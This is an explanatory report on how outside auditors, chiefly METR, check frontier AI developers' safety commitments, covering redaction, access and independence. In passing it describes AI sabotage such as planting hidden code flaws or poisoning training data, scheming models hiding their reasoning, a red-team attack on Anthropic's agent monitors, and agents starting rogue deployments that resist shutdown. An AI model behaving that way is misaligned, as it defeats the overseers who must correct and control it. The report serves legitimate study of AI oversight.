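# Independent auditors and the long-term verification of AI developers' safety commitments

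## What AI developers promise and what checking a promise involves

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Google are the best known. The boundary of the frontier is a matter of convention; *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes any general-purpose model whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. The developers warn that such models could do severe harm, for example by helping someone with little training to make a biological weapon, and they have published promises about how they will test, secure and restrain them. An independent auditor is an outside body that checks a developer's claims or conduct and that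 the developer neither owns nor directs.

Most of these promises appear in a safety framework, a published policy in which a developer states which risks it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a given level of capability. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, first proposed such policies, according to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since done the same.

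Governments encouraged the practice. At the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, hosted by Britain and South Korea, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and promised to publish safety frameworks. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Samsung and Zhipu.ai among the signatories. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) groups the eight Seoul promises under three aims: better risk management, more accountability, and enough transparency for outsiders. The commitments were voluntary, so a company that signed and then did nothing faced no penalty under the agreement itself.

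### Acts, duties and conditions

Some promises require a single action at a known time. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, OpenAI promises to test each covered model before deployment, using a suite of evaluations that measure proxies for whether the model has reached a new tier of risk. This kind of promise is the easiest to check, because the developer either ran the tests before release or did not, and it should have dated results to show.

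A standing duty is a commitment with no end date. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose current version took effect on July 8, 2026, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its "ASL-3 protections", the company's name for a set of safeguards that includes filters on dangerous requests, access controls and security measures against theft of the model. If a company kept such a duty for 300 days and broke it on the next, an auditor who visited on day 200 would not know about the breach.

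Other promises are conditional. Under its policy, for example, Anthropic will delay development and deployment as needed if it has built, or will soon build, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. A highly capable model is roughly one that could replace the company's entire research staff at competitive cost, or that dramatically speeds up AI progress. The delay would last until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic itself judges whether the condition holds and when it has lapsed, and it concedes that in many cases it will not have enough information to tell.

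OpenAI's actions in August 2026 give one example of how a condition works in practice. On August 7, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the "Critical" threshold for hacking ability in the Preparedness Framework, the older of OpenAI's two safety frameworks. Eleven days later, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and was still holding back its largest planned run. The company cited the Astra evidence and a security incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

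OpenAI probably did make a real sacrifice for safety, but the post does not give the dates of the pause or identify any outsider who confirmed it. OpenAI also did not tie the pause to a particular clause of its framework, which it said it would now revise. Even a reader who believes the account cannot tell whether OpenAI kept a promise or made a sensible decision that no promise required.

### Four activities that people call auditing

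People in this field use "audit", "evaluation" and "assessment" loosely, which hides differences in how much assurance a clean result provides. A developer might promise, for example, to secure its model's weights, which are the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring, so theft undoes most other safeguards at once.

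| Activity | Question about the weights | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation | Is the model dangerous enough for theft to matter? | Access to the model; results of tests in areas such as biology and hacking |
| Compliance review | Does the company apply the controls it promised? | Access logs, lists of permissions, approval records, staff interviews |
| Adequacy assessment | Would those controls stop the likely thieves? | A description of the attackers, results of simulated break-ins, comparison with outside security standards |
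| Guarantee | Will someone detect a lapse and make the company pay for it? | Continuing access to the evidence above, plus proof that the guarantor can and will impose a cost |

By outside assessment, the industry usually means model evaluation. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, says outside assessors can confirm the developer's own tests, test the model by different methods, and lend expertise that the developer lacks. It expressly excludes broader auditing and regulatory compliance. This work can be useful, but the assessors examine the model and its safeguards, not who can access the weights, so they could miss that the weights are stored on a badly protected server.

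Checking a company's security promises requires letting a reviewer see how it protects its model weights. Anthropic (2026) still has online an October 2024 description of the security controls it was then planning. Staff would get only temporary access to weights, after a prompt on a hardware device, a stated justification and another employee's approval. Decoy weights would help to catch intruders. Anthropic called the description non-binding, but it shows how checkable such a promise can become, since each control leaves records that a reviewer could sample. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* describes both the benefits and the drawbacks of these reviews, including a risk to information security. That risk is especially serious here because a reviewer who learns how a company guards its weights becomes another target for bribery or hacking.

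A developer can breach a safety commitment without creating much danger, or keep its commitments and still be unsafe. When Anthropic reviewed its own first year under the policy, it reported four shortfalls, including a round of evaluations that finished three days late and some tests that omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. The company judged that the danger was minimal in every case. A developer may also respond to a breach by loosening the rule. Anthropic's revised policy lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six.

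The opposite case is more worrying. In May 2025 Anthropic amended its security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders or insiders compromised by a state. Anthropic argued that few employees could carry out such a theft, and that most of the threats the standard addressed came from elsewhere. That may be right, but after the change a reviewer could find the company in full compliance even if its controls would not stop a skilled employee working for a foreign government. Only an adequacy assessment would examine whether the exclusion was wise. Anthropic's policy now provides for a third-party compliance review about once a year, but the review covers only procedure, not substantive outcomes.

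Brundage and colleagues use "frontier AI auditing" to mean checking both compliance and adequacy. Outside auditors with deep access to non-public information verify a developer's safety and security claims and measure its systems and practices against relevant standards. Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much confidence each can support, and argue that the grades at which an auditor hardly needs to trust the company are not yet feasible.

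Today's frameworks offer little that resembles a guarantee. Under Anthropic's policy, outside reviewers of its risk reports (the company's written assessments of the dangers its models pose) may publish criticism, but the policy gives them no power to penalize the company, so they act only as monitors. Whether their criticism has consequences for the company depends on how customers, employees, investors and governments respond.

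### How far public information goes

Wang and colleagues used companies' own publications to check an earlier set of promises, which 16 companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each quoted verbatim from the commitments, which gave 480 pairs of company and indicator. For each pair, they searched the company's public documents up to December 31, 2024, ignoring leaks and press reports. A company got one point if its documents contained sufficient evidence and zero otherwise. Two authors scored every pair independently and agreed on 363 of them (75.6%), and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

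The 16 companies' average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, and Apple scored lowest with 13%. Of the eight commitments, companies scored worst on securing model weights. The paper gives the average for that commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, because Palantir has zero in the text and full marks in the table. Whichever Palantir score is correct, at least ten of the 16 companies had published nothing that earned any points for protecting weights.

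A score of zero means that the researchers did not find sufficient evidence, so the ten companies that scored zero on securing their model weights may have excellent security or none. Several of them hardly develop models. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, none of the promises required companies to publish evidence, and companies have reasonable grounds for keeping the details of their security private.

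A point is also weaker evidence that a company kept its promise than it looks. Anthropic earned one for an insider-threat programme because its security standard mentions such a programme, but public documents cannot show whether the programme runs or has ever caught anyone. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although the study notes that encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Fourteen companies got full marks for watermarking audio and images, many of them because they make no models that produce either. The study is a careful measure of disclosure, as it makes clear, and it recommends that future commitments spell out what evidence would count as fulfilment. For weight security, though, the evidence that matters is in logs that no company will publish, so someone has to inspect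 them inside the company.

### Why duration matters

A single inspection inside the company is not enough either. Brundage and colleagues warn that a sound audit conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. They propose that auditors state the conditions on which each finding depends and withdraw the finding when those conditions no longer hold. For example, an auditor who approved the controls on one computing cluster in January would know little about the cluster to which the company moved its model weights in June.

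The people behind a promise can change too. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relates a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team remains. Outsiders could not readily settle whether the company still had the team behind its best-known safety promises, which suggests that they would find it harder still to check access logs.

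Competition tends to change how developers word their promises. Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, which implied that it would pause if necessary. It then rewrote the policy and dropped that language, arguing that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. Anthropic had also promised to meet, on its own, a demanding security standard meant to protect model weights from theft by states. The new policy made that standard a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic kept the protections it already had in place.

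People disagree about how much of a retreat this was. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, pointed out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy and had said it might do so if other developers did not adhere to similar commitments, though he granted that readers could easily have thought the policy more binding. Williams and Freund began with a rather negative view and ended up more positive, because they thought an honest statement of limits was better than a promise that nobody will keep. That seems right, but it is little consolation to anyone who relied on the old wording. An auditor could also have found Anthropic compliant in January and again in March, even though in between Anthropic had dropped the promise that many outsiders cared about most. Anthropic does publish a log of changes, and its board must approve each one in consultation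 with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. These measures make a weakening visible but don't prevent it. The policy has gone through nine versions since 2023, five of them in 2026.

These promises face what theorists call a commitment problem, in which people do not believe a promise because they can see that the promiser will later have reason to break it. For example, OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, and a company in a close race will be under constant pressure to cut back on monitoring.

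Whether an outside auditor can help depends heavily on the terms of the engagement. Six points matter most, and they apply as well to a peacekeeping mission or a pollution inspector as to an AI evaluator:

1. Who chooses the auditor? A developer with a free choice can avoid the reviewer most likely to find the unlocked door.
2. Who pays? An auditor who lives on the developer's fees has a reason to be gentle.
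3. What may the auditor see? Reading a policy on access to weights is very different from reading the access logs.
4. What may the auditor publish? Some developers hold an approval right, which lets them stop a report altogether. A redaction right is narrower and lets them remove only specified kinds of information.
5. Who can end the arrangement, and would the public hear of it?
6. What follows from a bad finding?

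Anthropic's policy provides for a yearly compliance review but gives little detail on these questions. Anthropic commissions the review, so it presumably chooses and pays the reviewer. The two-sentence clause does not specify what the reviewer may see or publish, and it attaches no consequence to a failed review. Anthropic's board could end the arrangement by amending the policy, though the change would appear in the public log.

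## METR's checks on Anthropic from 2023 to 2026

On the public record, no outside body has checked any frontier developer as often as METR has checked Anthropic. According to METR's *Updates*, it began as ARC Evals, a team inside the research nonprofit Alignment Research Center, and took its present name in December 2023. Its staff first tested Claude under a confidentiality agreement. By October 2026, six of them had desks and laptops at Anthropic. METR's access grew a great deal over those years, but its freedom to publish grew less steadily. Anthropic removed most of the best evidence from METR's most ambitious assessment of the company.

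### Pilots that METR would not call audits

ARC Evals, which later became METR, ran informal trials on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude to explore what an audit might involve. After some people mistook these trials for oversight, METR clarified in a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, that it had not audited either model and had never meant to claim that it had.

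One reason was secrecy. METR worked under nondisclosure agreements, so it was neither allowed nor required to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. Nor did anyone formally expect the results to affect the decision to release a model. METR also lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation. With GPT-4, the testers could not fine-tune the model (train it further on particular tasks), and they never had the final version, which could handle longer texts and solve problems better than the versions they tested. OpenAI conceded in its GPT-4 documentation that reliably judging the dangers would require both fine-tuning the model and testing the final version.

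The missing right to disclose is the worst of these defects for a reader who wants to know whether a company keeps its promises. If ARC Evals had found something alarming in Claude and Anthropic had released the model anyway, the public might have learned only that outside experts had tested it, which would have sounded reassuring. METR said at the time that it wanted formal arrangements with guaranteed access but did not yet have them.

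### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a pilot risk report on sabotage, by which it meant harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. For example, a model might plant hidden flaws in code or poison the data used to train its successors. Anthropic argued that the risk from its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. It based this on three general claims: Opus 4 was unreliable at long and complex tasks, it could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them, and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

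Anthropic asked METR to check this argument, and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) appeared in October. METR read the unredacted report, a draft critique by an internal Anthropic team, and the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Opus 4 fell below a higher autonomy threshold. It also sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of facts its verdict would depend on. It followed up in writing and in interviews with staff, and asked, among other things, whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. Anthropic filled in the checklist, but METR could not publish the answers.

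METR agreed that the risk was low but disagreed with part of Anthropic's reasoning. Anthropic had relied on the assumption that a scheming model would reveal itself in its written reasoning. METR thought that Opus 4 could in theory act on bad goals "instinctually", without spelling them out, but considered this unlikely, partly because Opus 4 was not very capable. METR's conclusion therefore depended in part on the model's limited capability, and that part of the argument would not apply to a much stronger model.

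Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on what Anthropic had cut from the published report. METR considered the scope of the cuts, the reasons given, the balance between Anthropic's interests and the public's, and whether the cuts affected any of METR's disagreements. It found them small and reasonable. On METR's advice, Anthropic added a description of some withheld information about how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model.

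According to a footnote in METR's review, an earlier draft listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the published version listed three significant and nine minor. Anthropic had fixed many of the problems in between. The fixes improved its report, but readers of the published review could not see many of METR's original objections.

METR handled this better in 2026. In March, METR (2026) published separate reviews of the February 11 and March 3 versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, with an appendix on how the two reviews differed. For these reviews, METR saw five passages that Anthropic cut from the public text and a draft of the internal critique, and it received answers to more than two dozen questions. In May, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on the same evidence.

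That May review covered the part of Anthropic's February risk report about automated R&D, in which AI models take over AI research. METR (2026) was harsher here, finding that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR then published an updated review that took Anthropic's planned changes into account, and promised to publish again if the final wording differed in a way that affected its opinion. This precaution is useful because a company could otherwise win approval for one text and publish another.

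In March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking a subset of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR reviewed the section on misalignment in high-stakes settings in Anthropic's August risk report. According to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR had doubts about the method but agreed that the risk was low.

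The same August report provides the best example of what an outside reader can add. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what METR found in the private version, where Anthropic put its central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's public statement was probably true, but readers without the private version could not have known how close the estimate was to a doubling.

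### The September pledge and the bargaining that followed

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that called on the industry to slow down. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the essay's passage on auditors. Amodei wanted every frontier company to give embedded evaluators, such as METR, "ongoing, employee-like access." The evaluators would verify that the company followed its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training methods as well as its finished products. He said Anthropic would do this without waiting for anyone else, and that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control."

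The companies initially sought stricter terms. Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that as late as October 5 both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. By October 8, according to one of the sources, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved past that demand. The companies also feared that embedded evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from being embedded at one company while working at another. A contract seen by Reuters already let a company block the publication of confidential information.

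Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, criteria and conclusions, and chose what to publish. With new firms, it kept the right to comment on and approve reports while the firms learned how its models worked and the two sides got used to each other.

These two accounts are fairly consistent. Anthropic did not deny that it had sought control in some of its talks, and confirmed that it wanted the right to approve newcomers. The problem would exist even if everyone behaved well, because the facts that help an outsider judge a model's risk are often the ones competitors most want. Banning evaluators from working for two companies at once would protect secrets, but it would also make an evaluator more dependent on the one company that gave it access.

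### Six people with employee access

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. It also described a three-tier ladder, which Reuters reported the same day.

| Tier | What evaluators see | What they may publish |
|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Nothing without Anthropic's approval |
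| Second | More information | Reports without approval, subject to redactions they can dispute in public |
| Third | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment staff see | Similar to the second tier |

METR is the only evaluator in the third tier. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in the first. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after the review. A trial period is sensible before a company shares secrets, but a first-tier evaluator needs Anthropic's approval both to publish and to move up, so it has a reason to keep its first reports mild.

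The six METR staff have company computers, office space and access to internal tools. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic's employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. Customer data, legally privileged communications and the internal architecture of Anthropic's models are off limits. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic worries about leaks of the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share architectural details, after an internal approval, when a question requires them.

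METR now has much broader publication rights than it had in 2023. It may publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic may redact only narrow categories of information that it must define in advance. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing what Anthropic removed. An unreasonable redaction would therefore embarrass Anthropic, though readers cannot settle the dispute for themselves.

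METR's own rules make its official reports more important. METR tells its staff not to comment on AI companies based on non-public information, and to avoid sweeping statements about them except in official communications. An embedded researcher who saw something troubling could not hint at it at a conference without breaking these rules, and would have to put the warning in a report that Anthropic could redact.

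Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision. A large bank understands its own risks better than any outsider can, so regulators station examiners inside it to spot dangers before they reach the public. Anthropic admits that the parallel is imperfect. The biggest difference is that Anthropic invited METR in and could presumably ask it to leave, which a bank cannot do with its examiners.

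The invitation's duration is unclear. Neither Infobae's detailed account of the announcement nor Reuters's account gives a fixed term, renewal date or notice period. Infobae reports that the METR team works under enforceable agreements, but as Clubic describes them, these bind the team in return for its access, and Anthropic's obligations may be much looser. Unless the agreements contain a minimum term that neither Infobae nor Reuters reported, Anthropic could end METR's access on short notice, although it would struggle to do so quietly after announcing the arrangement publicly.

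### An assessment without most of its evidence

The largest test of deep access so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From August 12 to October 29, METR's staff studied how much Anthropic's use of AI was speeding up its development of new AI, since a large speed-up could produce dangerous abilities with little warning.

The blogger thezvi reproduces METR's summary of the evidence it saw in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR had test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and efficiency, staff surveys, records of how much code people and AI agents wrote, and about 15 interviews with key employees. The two Anthropic researchers who knew most about the subject met METR often and did some of the data collection and analysis. In a few cases, Anthropic refused to share relevant information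 because it was too sensitive.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing research work. It saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident about this because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information. An auditor working from only the first batch of documents would probably have got some of this wrong.

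METR then sent Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, not just the narrow categories it had announced in October. It redacted heavily, removing most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR could state its main conclusions freely and tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions and which findings depended on the redacted material. METR also added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

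This is much better than the silence about the early pilots. Still, readers get METR's verdict but little of the basis for it, and METR itself acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgment far more than would be ideal. The broader redaction right may have applied because the work began two months before Anthropic announced the narrower one. Later reports by the embedded team should show more clearly how narrow the new categories are in practice.

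A committee of the British House of Commons soon had the same problem when it asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. On December 4, Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, White (2026), replied in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but would not supply the missing material. White accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify and called it a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), answered the same day that commercial secrecy might justify keeping the report from the public but did not prevent Anthropic from showing it to Parliament in confidence. Byrne asked for a copy by December 11.

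Byrne has a point. Anthropic's stated reason for the cuts is that publication would help other AI developers, and a confidential reading by a parliamentary committee would not obviously do that, although committees can leak. If only METR and Anthropic ever see the evidence, nobody else can check METR's work.

### How independent METR is

METR is funded mainly by donations. It lists among its supporters the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), several foundations and Britain's AI Security Institute, and it earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies, and it is not allowed to accept donations from employees of frontier developers or at their direction. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Under its conflict-of-interest policy, it must reduce conflicts where it can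 and disclose the rest in its reports on companies.

It does, however, accept large quantities of free tokens, the units in which AI companies sell the use of their models. A theft gave outsiders some idea of their value. According to METR (2026), a researcher with no access to sensitive material was running AI agents on a personal cloud server in March 2026, and the login page protecting the server silently failed. An attacker asked one of the agents for its access key to public models and used the key for three weeks. The tokens would have cost about $600,000. METR did not notice for a while, partly because its normal work uses so many tokens and partly because it was not paying for them.

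In May hackers targeted METR again, apparently hoping to reach frontier models. During the same period, METR had accidentally exposed a database containing some sensitive model output. An independent researcher found and reported the exposure, and METR found no evidence that the hackers had got in. It has since hired a security lead and separated its public websites from its internal systems. METR deserves credit for publishing all this, but the episodes make Anthropic's caution about trade secrets easier to understand, since each outsider given deep access adds another way for secrets to leak.

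Gyges doubts that METR is independent in any meaningful sense, and points out that free tokens are worth money even if METR would never resell them. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges also traces some of METR's funding to Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving funded the Alignment Research Center when METR was still part of it. More recently, METR received $10 million from a programme that Coefficient Giving had funded at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Gyges suspects that Coefficient Giving always meant that money for METR, but admits having no proof. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic, led the 2026 rewrite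 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and is married to its president.

None of this shows that METR has skewed a finding. Its record is mild evidence that it hasn't, since it publicly called one of Anthropic's arguments inadequate in May, and Anthropic gave it more access than any other evaluator in October. But those criticisms were about the quality of an argument, and a finding that Anthropic should hold back a finished model would strain the relationship much more. By Anthropic's own standard, an evaluator should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR easily meets the equity requirement, but its independence is more doubtful because it needs access to frontier models to study them, and the companies decide who gets that access. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know, even if no one says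 so, that they give something up in return for their privileged access.

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier lab. He said they would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents, and nobody would hear about the things they never reached. METR had only about 35 employees, by Gyges's count, while Anthropic has thousands. Krell still preferred the arrangement to nothing and thought people should treat it as a pilot. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security was delighted that a company had volunteered for such scrutiny.

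Strand is right that this is rare, and six well-placed people can find a good deal, as one researcher's three-week attack on Anthropic's monitoring had already shown. But a team that size can investigate only a few questions deeply, and it can't rule out problems in the places it did not look. METR's new funding would let it hire more people, but Anthropic decides how many of them to let in. Gyges's complaint that Anthropic can opt out whenever it likes would apply equally to a much larger team.

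### The policy that kept changing

Amodei's pledge would give METR a new task. When METR reviewed risk reports, it assessed whether Anthropic's arguments about danger were sound. METR's list of its work up to November 5, 2026, includes no review of Anthropic's compliance with its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anyone attempting such a review would first have to decide which version of the policy to use.

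Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), from September 2023, sorted models and safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Anthropic promised to define each level before it reached the one below, so it would define ASL-4, including the warning signs that a model was getting close to it, before training a model that required ASL-3. In October 2024 it replaced this policy with what it called a more flexible approach. According to the announcement quoted in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, it kept its commitment not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. At the end of 2024, Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios* reported that, in practice, Anthropic would delay a model's release until fixes were in place if the model came close to certain dangerous abilities, such as significantly helping someone to build a biological weapon.

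In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the policy then in force lacked the detailed warning signs for ASL-4 that the 2023 version had promised. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that the 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic later added, correctly, that its current policy did set capability thresholds for ASL-4, although these were less specific than the original promise. The main list of changes on its website did not mention that the promise had been removed, though a marked-up PDF linked from the same page did.

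Anthropic could have passed an audit of Opus 4 on this point under its May 2025 policy, but would have failed under the September 2023 text. METR reviewed the model five months later and saw some of the internal evidence Anthropic had used to place it below ASL-4. But the review covered sabotage risk, so METR did not assess whether Anthropic had kept its 2023 promise.

The February 2026 rewrite went much further, dropping the language implying that Anthropic would pause on its own. In October, the critic Nathan Calvin included the change in a list of complaints about the company. According to thezvi, Amodei answered that the changes were necessary for flexibility and listed sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety. One was to keep a powerful class of models from general release between February and June 2026, until stronger safeguards against hacking were ready. An embedded evaluator could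 check that account against internal records. If the account is accurate, it is good evidence of how Anthropic behaved that spring, but weaker evidence of what it will do next year, because the company has kept the freedom to choose differently.

Even when a company controls the text of its commitments, an auditor can hold it to the version in force on a given date and record which promises have disappeared since the last visit. The auditor cannot make an old promise binding again, but with enough access it could test the reason given for a change. Anthropic justified the February rewrite by pointing to competitors, and internal documents might show whether the people who made the decision were worried about something else.

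Even a promise that doesn't change may depend on how Anthropic interprets it. For example, its promise to delay development takes effect if Anthropic judges that a model dramatically speeds up AI progress and that no competitor is close behind. After reading METR's November assessment alongside the policy, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. If so, the first condition may well be met. The second depends on what other companies have built in private. METR has worked with several of them, but its confidentiality rules restrict what it learns about an unreleased model to the researchers on that project, so METR's team at Anthropic probably could not use it.

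## METR's joint risk report on four developers

For four weeks in early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how the companies used them. An auditor who works at only one company cannot see how close its competitors are, but METR could look at all four at once. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) came out in May.

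METR assessed whether AI agents working inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents that runs without any human's knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents at the time could plausibly have started a small one, but could not have made one that would survive a determined effort to shut it down. METR did not check whether the companies had kept their safety commitments.

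### From recruitment to publication

METR had announced the idea the previous autumn in its *Progress Report* (2025). METR planned to assess each company as a whole, repeat the assessments periodically, and combine the results into public reports on the entire industry. It told donors it could use about $5 million for this work in 2026. As usual, METR took no payment from the companies.

METR started the project, so the companies did not pick their assessor the way Anthropic picks reviewers for its own risk reports, though each company could refuse to take part. In its summary, METR names the four that took part but does not mention whether it approached others.

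METR's law firm, Neal & Leroy (2026), helped design the pilot and negotiate the agreements. Some earlier contracts had required METR to submit its evaluation reports to the company for approval. In the pilot, no company had the right to approve the public report, but each could remove non-public facts about itself and could leave the pilot.

METR then asked each company what its best models could do, how staff used and monitored AI internally, and how fast progress was going. Companies also told METR privately about incidents in which their agents had misbehaved. Along with the models, METR got their raw chains of thought, the unedited reasoning a model writes out as it works on a problem. These were useful because an agent that plans to deceive someone may write the plan down.

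METR also ran its own tests. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), it used six benchmarks, four of them its own, and eight open-ended challenges, which included hacking METR's infrastructure and working out how to mimic sunlight. METR sorted the evidence into means (what harm agents could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether they could succeed despite the safeguards).

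METR had deeper evidence on Anthropic than on the other three companies because it also drew on its three-week attack on Anthropic's monitoring, which a member of Anthropic's staff had initiated separately. The others had not yet hosted anything similar. This difference gives companies an incentive to limit scrutiny, because one that offers assessors only the minimum gives them less to criticise and may look better than it is.

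METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved the non-public facts that METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report, which runs to more than 300 pages. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication. It presented this as notice rather than a request for permission, but it made small corrections and added some information in response to their comments.

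### Control over the facts

A company could delete or anonymise any non-public fact about itself that supported METR's conclusions, but not the conclusions themselves. METR marked a deletion in the report only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it admitted was a subjective judgement. It said the companies had removed nothing important to those conclusions beyond the deletions it marked. But they had removed a number of interesting details that supported its main claims, and METR did not mark all of these.

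METR says much less was cut from the joint report than from its later study of Anthropic, from which the company removed most of the best evidence. But several small deletions can together make a report less convincing. If a company tells METR about five incidents and lets it publish only one, METR's conclusion may be just as sound, but a sceptical reader has less reason to believe it.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) later argued in a personal capacity that evaluators should publish their methods and evidence. Outside scientists have to trust that evaluators are not lying, but they should be able to read the evidence and disagree with the evaluators' judgment on hard scientific questions. Publication also helps competitors share safety methods, which is hard to do privately for legal and social reasons. And it makes an evaluator who is too friendly to the companies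 easier to spot, because readers can see when an investigation is weak.

Cotra accepts that trade secrets and limited staff time rule out full disclosure. The joint report probably comes closest to this standard where METR relied on public models and published research. It probably falls furthest short where METR relied on what companies told it about their own private operations, which outsiders most need an auditor to examine.

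### Silent exit

Companies could withdraw entirely as well as redact information. A company could leave for any reason until it approved the first piece of non-public information for the public report, and the public would not learn that it had taken part.

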